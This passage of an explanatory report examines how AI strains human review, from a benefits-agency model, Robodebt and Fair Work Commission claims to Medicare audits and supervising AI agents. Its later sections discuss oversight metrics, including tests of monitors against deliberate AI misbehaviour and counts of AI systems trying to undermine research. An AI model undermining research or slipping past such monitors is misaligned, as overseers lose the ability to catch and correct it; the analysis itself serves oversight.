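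Measures of quality stayed roughly flat. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy developers were, the researchers found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that nothing got worse, because neither measure captures failures in use, undiscovered defects, or code that will be hard to maintain. With 3.1 times as many changes, a constant share would also mean 3.1 times as many reversals.

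The researchers are less sure how much of the extra output AI caused, because developers chose when to start using the tools. Their main estimate is that AI raised each developer's output by about 1.5 times, with smaller effects under some other methods. The doubling of load per reviewer is a count, so it does not depend on that estimate. But the researchers had no comparison firm for the changes in review, and this company was unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new code repositories. Other firms may see a smaller surge or respond to it differently. Software firms can also test code automatically and reverse a bad change, whereas a benefits agency may not be able to undo the harm from a wrongly stopped payment.

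### When faster handling lengthens waits

AI can also shorten the average time staff spend on a case and still make the next case wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, explain this with a standard formula for the wait before a review begins:

$$\text{wait} = \frac{u}{1-u} \times \frac{1+v}{2} \times t$$

Here $v$ measures how much handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). If $v$ is 1, adding the time for the review itself gives the simpler formula above. A few very long cases raise $v$ sharply, and every case behind them has to wait.

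In the paper's example, a person handles a case in about an hour, with little variation. With AI, the person spends half an hour checking a draft. In 15% of cases, an error gets through and causes more than two hours of extra work on average. The average handling time falls to 0.85 hours, but $v$ rises from 0.10 to 1.25.

If a new case arrives every two hours on average, AI raises the wait before handling from 33 minutes to 42. If nine cases arrive every ten hours, AI cuts the wait from about five hours to three, because a busier office benefits more from any saving in average handling time. AI lengthens waits only if the office would have been busy less than about 76% of the time without it.

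The damage in this example is small. AI saves nine minutes of handling per case, which offsets most of the added wait, so the AI-assisted route is never more than about a minute slower overall. Errors that were rarer but took much longer to rework would do more harm.

The model is more useful for judging whether AI can help an overloaded office keep up. With the same handling times, if new work exceeds capacity by 10%, the office must send at least 61% of its cases through AI to stop the backlog growing. Above about 18%, even sending every case through AI is not enough. The software's drafting speed does not affect these results, because the limit is the time people spend checking drafts and repairing mistakes.

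Bartolucci and Vivo also show why reviewers might sensibly check less when they are busy. Each minute they spend on one draft delays everyone behind it, so checking causes more total delay when the queue is longer. In one calculation, risky drafts become more common and lengthen the queue, and reviewers go from skipping drafts with less than an 11% chance of containing an error to skipping those with less than a 33% chance.

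The model is theoretical, and its numbers are illustrative. The silent approvals at the software firm fit its prediction about busy reviewers, but there is less evidence there of the rework that lengthens waits in the model. AI-written changes needed no more rounds of revision than others, but He and colleagues could not see incidents after release, when some of that rework would occur.

### Limiting what enters review

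Naito argues that adding reviewers cannot keep up with demand that grows by a constant percentage each year. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps much more, which is the reason to limit what people can submit.

The proposal is for institutions that anyone can write to, such as patent offices and scientific journals. Each submission gets a score that estimates the work of reviewing it from features that software can count, such as pages and references. A submission with twice the usual number of both might score four. A cap limits reviewers' total hours, say to 100 a week. Anyone whose submission exceeds a set score or their personal allowance must pay an extra cost to enter the queue. Nobody judges the content at this stage, because a person would use up reviewers' limited hours and an AI system might make mistakes.

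As the extra burden, Naito considers making people wait at an office that checks their identity. The base wait might be two hours, so a submission eight times over the threshold would require a 16-hour wait. Someone who generated 100,000 drafts in an afternoon could not wait at the office 100,000 times to submit them.

The cap prevents reviewers from being overloaded, but applicants may not get an answer. If the institution admits more work than its reviewers can finish, the backlog still grows. If it limits admission to prevent that and demand keeps growing, it must admit a smaller and smaller share of the work.

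The invented agency gets 2% of its 10 million decisions wrong. Suppose again that 20% of the wrongly treated claimants appeal and 2% of the others do. That makes 236,000 appeals, but the agency's reviewers can hear only 100,000 even if they do nothing else. If the agency chose which appeals to hear by lottery, about 23,000 people with a valid appeal would be excluded.

A waiting requirement would exclude people less evenly than a lottery. It would most burden disabled people, people who live far from an office, and people with low incomes, while a rich company could hire people to wait. Naito acknowledges this and does not recommend the scheme, using it only to prove that a mechanism with the required properties can exist. Naito instead recommends starting with submission limits at journals and private platforms. Courts are a much harder case because access to them is a right.

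Naito's simulations suggest that the full design would delay overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. The ranges behind that figure are assumptions, because nobody has tried the design. In most simulations, the advantage disappears if applicants learn to get around the score within about six years, which they may well do. When the European Patent Office began charging extra for applications with many claims, applicants filed fewer claims without narrowing the protection they sought, and AI makes that sort of rewriting easier.

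It is simpler to limit the number of submissions. In 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, began allowing each person only two submissions a month. If people respond by making each submission longer, such a limit will control the number of submissions but not the hours needed to review them.

### Robodebt and the missing queue

In Australia's robodebt scheme, the government agency Centrelink used software that sent out roughly as many notices in a week as its staff had been able to investigate by hand in a year. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* describes this increase as the aim of the design.

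The department avoided a backlog by dropping the officers' checks, which shifted the work to recipients. They had to find the evidence themselves, and the scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Someone who received a notice in 2016 might have needed payslips from six years earlier. An agency that measured only its own hours would have recorded the change as a gain in efficiency.

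The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The government had raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It recovered 750 million. The commission also heard evidence that welfare fraud was minuscule, Information Age reports, so there was little reason to think the old procedure had missed enough crime to justify so many notices.

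A shortage of reviewers does not explain why the scheme lasted so long, because a tribunal had enough time to find the error. APRA notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019. In the meantime, oversight bodies held several inquiries and the tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each ruling could correct one person's debt but did not oblige the department to stop applying the same rule to everyone else.

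A limit on intake would have been easy to justify here because Centrelink decided for itself how many notices to send. Naito's proposal, by contrast, restricts what the public can submit, so it risks shutting out people with good claims. If Centrelink had sent only as many notices as its officers could check, no claimant would have lost access to anything, and the unlawful rule would have been applied to far fewer people. Centrelink would have recovered any genuine overpayments more slowly.

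### More claims at Australia's Fair Work Commission

AI can also increase the demand for review by making it easier to complain. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, hears claims of unfair dismissal. It received a little over 30,000 applications a year until about 2023, then 40,190 in 2023–24 and 44,075 in 2024–25, according to Dynamic Business. It received another 44,039 in the first ten months of 2025–26, according to the commission's *General Manager statement* (2026). At that pace, the full-year total would be about 53,000.

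The tribunal's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, attributes most of the growth to AI. Hatcher (2026) points out in *President’s statement* that the number of dismissal claims followed the state of the labour market until about the time AI tools became popular. Staff also began to see AI-written language in many applications. In an earlier speech, Hatcher called this explanation "the only reasonable inference", according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*.

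The inference is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Early results from research for the commission indicate that a significant share of applicants use AI, but some of them would have applied anyway. New laws have also added to the tribunal's work, as Australian Mining Review's *AREEA calls for FWC reform amid surge in workplace claims* notes. More applicants now represent themselves, which may be only partly due to AI.

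AI may increase the time each claim takes as well as the number of claims. Hatcher says AI tools can give people unrealistic hopes of winning and can generate made-up facts or court rulings, which the tribunal and the employer must then spend time checking. In one example Hatcher gave, according to Dynamic Business, an AI tool suggested compensation of $15,000 to $40,000 in response to a partly invented dismissal story, and the whole exercise took less than ten minutes.

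Murray Furlong, the tribunal's general manager, described the effects in an email included in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *FOI documents for release*. By the end of January 2026, cases waiting with tribunal members had risen by 1,215 in a year, or 45%, and cases waiting with staff had risen by 1,473, or 55%. Those figures imply that the total backlog grew from about 5,400 cases to 8,100. Staff were processing 57% of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90%.

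Little's law turns these totals into waiting times. The tribunal finalised just over 43,000 cases in 2024–25, so 5,400 open cases imply an average wait of about six and a half weeks. This fits the tribunal's figures for that year, when it finished half of its cases within five weeks and 90% within twelve. At the same completion rate, the average wait in January 2026 would be nearly ten weeks, or about eight if the tribunal had sped up enough to match new applications.

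The tribunal also has to cut its budget by about 11%, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026). It is letting cases wait and trying to spend less time on them. In a pilot, staff contact the parties early and try to settle suitable disputes informally, holding a conference only if necessary. The tribunal is also developing an AI tool to help staff check workplace agreements before a member decides whether to approve them.

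The tribunal has issued rules on the use of AI rather than capping the number of claims. The rules took effect on 20 October 2026 and apply to every document in a case, according to QLS Proctor's *FWC issues Guidance Note on AI use* (2026). The draft that Hatcher published in March required people to declare any use of AI and confirm that they had checked the result. Careful applicants may now catch some invented rulings before the tribunal has to. The rules will probably do less to limit the number of claims, because a declaration takes little effort and the tribunal has no reliable way to tell who has used AI without declaring it.

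New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority report similar patterns, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*.

Some of the new claims will be valid and come from people who previously could not have written an application or paid a lawyer. A rise in complaints can therefore uncover more mistakes even if it also brings in many weak cases. Suppose AI doubles the share of the invented agency's wrongly treated claimants who appeal, from 20% to 40%, and triples the share of other claimants who do, from 2% to 6%. Appeals rise from 236,000 to 668,000, and valid appeals double from 40,000 to 80,000.

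But the reviewers can still hear only 100,000 appeals. If they choose at random, they hear about 12,000 valid ones, down from 17,000. Unless the agency can pick out the stronger appeals without spending 45 minutes on each, fewer of the people it wronged will get a hearing, even though twice as many asked for one.

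## AI reviewers and people who supervise AI agents

An AI system may be able to sort sound decisions from doubtful ones much faster than people can. It could read every decision an agency makes and pass only the doubtful ones to staff, who would then spend their time on the decisions most likely to contain mistakes. How much this helps depends on how many decisions the system passes on and which mistakes it misses.

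### An AI check before the human one

The invented benefits agency makes 10 million decisions a year and gets 200,000 of them wrong. Suppose it buys an AI checker that flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the correct ones. The checker would flag 180,000 wrong decisions and 98,000 correct ones, or 278,000 cases in total. The escalation rate, the share of cases that an automated check passes to a person, would be 2.8%.

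At 45 minutes a case, the agency's 50 reviewers can examine only 100,000 of the flagged cases. If they choose these at random from the flagged cases, about 64,700 will be wrong. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors they review, so they will find about 51,800. They would find only 1,600 in a random sample of all decisions, so the AI checker helps them find about 32 times as many errors per hour.

| | Reviewers | Errors corrected | Remaining errors |
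|---|---|---|---|
| No AI check, random sample | 50 | 1,600 | 198,400 |
| AI check, people review 100,000 flagged cases | 50 | 51,800 | 148,200 |
| AI check, people review every flagged case | 139 | 144,000 | 56,000 |
| No AI check, people review every decision | 5,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 |

With 139 reviewers and the AI checker, the agency would do nearly as well as with 5,000 reviewers and no checker.

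When reviewers are scarce, false flags can matter more than missed errors, because sound decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If the checker caught only 50% of errors instead of 90%, the reviewers would find about 40,400 errors. If it kept its 90% catch rate but wrongly flagged 5% of sound decisions, it would flag 670,000 cases in total, and the reviewers would find only 21,500 errors.

A better checker alone cannot remove the shortage of reviewers, because even a perfect one would flag 200,000 cases, twice as many as the staff can examine. If the number of decisions doubled and the error rate stayed the same, the number of flagged cases would double too, but the reviewers would still find about 51,800 errors. A fixed staff can keep up only if the escalation rate falls as fast as the number of decisions grows. The rate can fall that fast without more missed errors only if the agency's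 decisions become more accurate.

The agency must also decide what to do with the 178,000 flagged cases that nobody opens. If it lets them stand, about 115,000 wrong decisions remain in place. If it lets the software reverse them all, it corrects those 115,000 but also overturns about 63,000 correct ones, and each reversal is a new automated decision. A more cautious agency would send reviewers first to the flagged cases that could do the most harm, such as those that end someone's payments.

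### Errors that the check never flags

The checker passes 20,000 wrong decisions. To learn how many there are, people have to sample the 9.7 million decisions it passes, of which about one in 490 is wrong.

A sample of 10,000 decisions that the checker passed would contain about 21 errors, of which the reviewers would notice 16. In the same hours, they could find 5,180 errors among the flagged cases. An agency that judges its reviewers by the errors they correct will therefore be tempted to drop the sample, but then it could not tell how many errors its checker misses in real cases.

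The sample also has to be fairly large. With 10,000 cases, the agency can estimate the number of missed errors to within about 9,000, if its reviewers overlook nothing. With 3,000 cases the margin is about 16,000, which is too wide for the agency to distinguish a checker that catches 98% of errors from one that catches 83%.

Reviewers probably miss a larger share of the errors in passed cases than in flagged ones, because people often miss what they rarely see. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged cases are wrong, so reviewers may catch more than 80% of those errors, but they may catch a far smaller share in the passed cases, where errors are very rare. Planting errors in both groups could measure these rates and also test the AI checker.

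### When the checker shares the mistake

The calculation so far assumes a 90% catch rate, but that rate can fall sharply if the checker makes the same mistakes as the software it checks. This could easily happen if both use the same underlying model or learned from the same past decisions.

Suppose that half of the agency's 200,000 errors come from one rule that both systems misread. The checker flags none of those errors and 90% of the other 100,000. Its true catch rate is then 45%, and 110,000 errors pass instead of 20,000. The reviewers find 38,300 errors in the 100,000 flagged cases they review, down from 51,800. If the agency had tested the checker on planted errors that did not involve the misread rule, it would still believe that the catch rate was 90%.

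The sample of passed cases is very useful here. In 3,000 of these cases, reviewers would notice about five errors if there were only the expected number. With the shared misreading, they would notice about 27, provided they knew the rule themselves. If the reviewers had learned the same wrong version, as Centrelink's staff had with income averaging, neither stage would find the fault.

A second AI checker may add less protection than its error rate suggests, because it may miss the same errors as the first. If two checkers each missed 10% of the 200,000 errors independently, only 2,000 would get past both. But if neither checker can detect 10,000 of the errors, at least that many get past both. The second checker also adds about 97,000 false flags. A checker that uses different evidence, such as payroll records instead of the claim form, is more likely to catch what the first one missed.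 The same concern applies to software firms that let AI review AI-written code, as the company that He and colleagues studied increasingly did.

### Medicare's plan to audit every insurer

The United States has planned a two-stage check of this kind for Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people who qualify for Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older Americans. The government pays an insurer more for members with more serious diagnoses, which gives insurers a reason to report as many as they can. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, audits the medical records of a sample of members to see whether the records support the diagnoses.

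These audits had fallen years behind. The last significant recovery was for 2007 payments, according to CMS (2025), although federal estimates put overpayments at about $17 billion a year. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would audit every eligible plan. Software would flag diagnoses that the records did not seem to support, and medical coders, who classify diagnoses from records, would verify the flags by hand.

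| | Before | Planned in May 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical coders | 40 | about 2,000 by September 2025 | in early 2026, CMS did not say whether it had hired any |
| Plans audited a year | about 60 | about 550 | audits of all eligible plans began with payments for 2019 |
| Sample per plan | 35 | 35 to 200 | 35 to 200, from the 2020 audits onwards |
| Flagging software | – | in use | CMS had still to acquire it in January 2026 |
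| Audits for 2018 to 2024 | unfinished | finished by early 2026 | still under way in August 2026 |

The plan relied on hiring at least as much as on software. At 35 members for each of 60 plans, the 40 coders had about 2,100 sampled members a year, or roughly 50 each. Even if CMS sampled 200 members from each of 550 plans, 2,000 coders would have 55 each, so the load per coder for one year's audits would barely change. The software presumably helped more with clearing seven years of audits at once.

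In January 2026, the acting head of CMS's audit group admitted in a memo to insurers, *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026), that the agency was still several years behind. CMS had also restored insurers' five-month window for submitting records after trying to cut it to three months. About a week after the memo, Healthcare Dive asked whether CMS had hired the promised coders. A spokesperson did not answer, but said discussions about "additional coder support" were continuing.

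The early 2026 target slipped badly. Insurers had until 28 August 2026 just to submit their records for the 2020 audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions*. The trade blog Healthcare Guys (2026) reported that the audits for 2021, 2023 and 2024 were only due to start during 2026.

CMS started audits of as many insurers as it had planned before it had shown that it had the staff to finish them. At the IRS, a drop in the number of audits started was an early sign that scrutiny was falling. At CMS, that number rose while the backlog remained, because opening an audit mainly requires the insurer to collect records. An agency in this position should report how many audits it finishes as well as how many it starts.

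A court ruling may have affected the programme as much as the staffing did. A 2023 rule allowed CMS to extrapolate, which means applying the error rate in a sample to everything the government had paid under a contract. Suppose an insurer receives $20,000 for each of 50,000 members, or $1 billion in total, and an audit of 200 members finds that 5% of the money paid for them was unjustified. CMS could recover about $50 million with extrapolation, but only about $200,000 without it.

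In September 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down parts of the rule in a case brought by the insurer Humana. The government appealed, and the dispute was still in court in May 2026, when the trade group America's Health Insurance Plans (2026) argued in a brief that the public had never had a chance to comment on a key part of CMS's reasoning.

On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed a rule that would change the audits again. The agency estimates that it could collect an average of about $9 billion for each payment year (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026). The government had expected the 2023 rule to bring in about $4.7 billion over a decade, so the new figure depends on a far larger recovery effort than any CMS has yet completed. *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the wider anti-fraud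 package that includes the audit changes. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

CMS has promised that certified human coders will make every decision that could lead to an overpayment finding, and that it will test the software fully first. This protects insurers from false flags, but errors that the software misses could still harm the government because the promise does not cover diagnoses that the software accepts. CMS could find missed errors by having coders read some of the records that the software did not flag.

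A separate Medicare pilot shows that AI can also create new queues. Since January 2026, patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures. Private companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) reports that within three months CMS had challenged four of the six companies over problems including backlogs and questionable denial patterns.

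The companies can earn a share of the savings when Medicare does not pay, so they have a financial reason to tolerate false flags. A clinician must review every denial, but the value of this safeguard depends on how closely the clinician reads the file. A company also loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but that depends on patients appealing, which Cigna expected only 5% of its patients to do.

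### How many agents one person can supervise

The checks described so far examine decisions one at a time. Someone who supervises AI agents may have to follow several long tasks at once. Robotics researchers faced this problem with people who operate several robots, and they estimate the limit with a measure called fan-out:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{time an agent runs unattended}}{\text{time to check it}} + 1$$

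If an agent can work for 20 minutes before it needs attention, and each check takes five minutes, fan-out is 20/5 + 1, or five agents. While the first agent works, the supervisor has time to check four others.

Five is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that the agents stop at evenly spaced times and the supervisor can switch between them instantly. If the supervisor needs another two and a half minutes to remember what each agent was doing, fan-out falls to 3.7. At the limit, the supervisor is also checking agents without a break, so an agent that stops early has to wait.

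A high fan-out does not show that supervision is good. Cutting the check from five minutes to one would raise fan-out from five agents to 21. Suppose each of the benefits agency's agents decides 400 claims in the 20 minutes between checks. A five-minute check would give the supervisor three-quarters of a second per claim, less than Cigna's doctors spent. With five agents each, two supervisors could nominally oversee more than 14 million decisions a year. An agency that reports fan-out should therefore also report the review time per decision.

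The time an agent runs unattended is also easy to misinterpret. In robotics, it means how long a robot can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. People may leave an agent alone for longer than that, and neglect would then raise a fan-out calculated from their habits.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long people leave the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to work. It measures this in turns, each lasting from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

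If each check takes five minutes, increasing an agent's working time from 25 to 45 minutes would raise fan-out from six agents to ten. But an agent that works almost twice as long probably produces more to check. If checking time grew in proportion, to nine minutes, fan-out would still be six. At the median turn length, someone who spent five minutes on each check could not keep up with even a second agent.

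### What approvals and interruptions show

Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise agents. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which the company considers compatible with effective oversight.

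There is a good case that users lose little by giving up approvals. Willison, who writes about AI and programming, argues that "confirmation fatigue" is real and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites a 93% approval rate for agents' requests. That rate alone does not prove that people approve without looking, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. But someone who clicks through dozens of prompts without reading them is not supervising, and automatic approval at least makes the lack of supervision visible in the records.

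The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence that experienced users are paying attention. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, but a user with automatic approval has to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users objected no more often. A fairer measure would add refusals to interruptions for both groups.

Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to correct the agent or add context in only about 3% of turns.

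The groups differ in more than experience. Anthropic's figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the tool more from the start, or used it for different work. The figures compare these users with newer ones, so they do not show that any individual became more or less careful.

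People can also interrupt an agent less often because it makes fewer mistakes and needs less correction. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interventions therefore cannot show whether people are watching closely.

Anthropic examined almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic notes that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Its AI model classified the actions from limited information and may have missed reviews that happened later.

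Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, so reviewers can concentrate on them. But even a small share can exceed reviewers' capacity. If the benefits agency's agents took ten actions for each of 10 million claims, 0.8% would be 800,000 irreversible actions a year, eight times as many as its reviewers can examine at 45 minutes each.

Agents can also escalate cases themselves. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation in 11%. These stops take little of the user's time, but they depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, so an agent that confidently misreads a benefits rule will not stop to ask about it.

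### Measures proposed for AI companies

Anthropic's data show how often people step in, which is easier to count than the errors they catch. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies that use AI to do AI research. The table lists the seven most directly relevant to oversight.

| Metric | What the company would record | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of oversight systems | how often they catch deliberate misbehaviour in a controlled experiment | capacity |
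| AI use in high-stakes decisions | how AI contributed to a decision, such as whether to release a model, and how closely people checked it | demand and oversight achieved |
| Researchers' time | hours spent on oversight and on other work | oversight achieved |
| Reviews of past work | the share of AI-produced work with defects, by how much human checking it had | oversight gap |
| Subversion incidents | how often, and how seriously, AI systems tried to undermine real research | demand |
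| Headcount | the number and seniority of researchers | capacity and oversight achieved |
| Permission lists | what AI systems may do with and without human approval | demand |

Chan and colleagues consider the survey of high-stakes decisions, the time records and the permission lists the most feasible starting points for companies. Headcount is also fairly easy to measure, and outsiders can estimate it from public sources. For commercially sensitive figures, such as the number of incidents, they suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry totals.

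The easiest metrics to collect are mostly inputs, like the staffing ratio and review time. These don't measure how well oversight works, since researchers could log many hours of it and still miss most defects. Fewer researchers would usually mean less oversight capacity, but if AI has taken over routine coding, those who remain may have more time for checking. Chan and colleagues add that researchers might instead spend that time making AI more capable, which could increase the demand for oversight.

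Incident counts are also difficult to interpret alone, because a company that looks less carefully will record fewer incidents. The controlled tests could help. If a company's systems caught 80% of test cases one year and 50% the next, a fall in recorded incidents over the same period would not be reassuring. The tests measure capacity under artificial conditions, though. Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together, and say that more AI involvement in high-stakes decisions would be especially worrying if defects in AI-produced work were also rising.

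### Whether checking can become cheaper

In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model of the arrival of advanced AI, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while limited human attention keeps the cost of verifying the result high. AI agents can therefore do more and more work that people cannot afford to check. The model also predicts that companies will profit from using unverified work, because others bear part of the harm.

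The benefits agency has the same incentive. If its software decides a claim for one cent and a 45-minute review costs $30, reviewing every claim makes each decision about 3,000 times as expensive. The agency saves $30 by skipping a review, but a claimant whose payments stop by mistake bears most of the loss.

The two-stage check supports part of this model. AI can read any number of decisions, but the number of cases that need a person still grows with the total. The agency could avoid this limit by letting its software settle flagged cases alone, but then no person would check those decisions.

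However, the cost of human verification could fall. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, as when software confirms a claimant's stated income against payroll records. Chan and colleagues point out that automated tools might carry out oversight better or more cheaply than people, and that a company can monitor AI agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. More capable systems might also make fewer errors. If the agency's software were wrong in 0.2% of cases instead of 2%, a checker that still caught 90% of errors and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of sound decisions would pass on about 28,000 cases. The existing staff could review them all and have most of their hours left.

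Other effects could increase the work of checking. Chan and colleagues warn that the results of AI research may be harder to understand and its errors harder to notice, and that researchers who do less of the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to judge it.

Which effect is larger probably depends on the kind of work. Verification should become easier where a test or an independent record can settle whether an answer is right. A ruling on whether a claimant is too ill to work has no such check, so a person may have to read the whole file. The model by Catalini, Hui and Wu is theoretical, so it cannot show how much work falls into each group.

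The number of people an agency needs to monitor an AI checker may grow much more slowly than the number of decisions, because the sample needed to estimate an error rate hardly grows with volume. A small staff could therefore keep measuring how well the checker works, though it could not protect every claimant. If errors became much rarer, the agency would need a larger sample to measure their rate with the same relative precision.

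Those staff would still need to know how to decide a claim. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect automation to remove the junior jobs in which people learn to judge such work, so the supply of competent reviewers could shrink as demand for them grows. The agency could counter this by having trainees decide a random sample of claims without seeing the software's answer. The trainees would learn the rules, and experienced staff could examine the claims on which the trainees and the software disagreed, looking for errors that the software and its checker had both missed.
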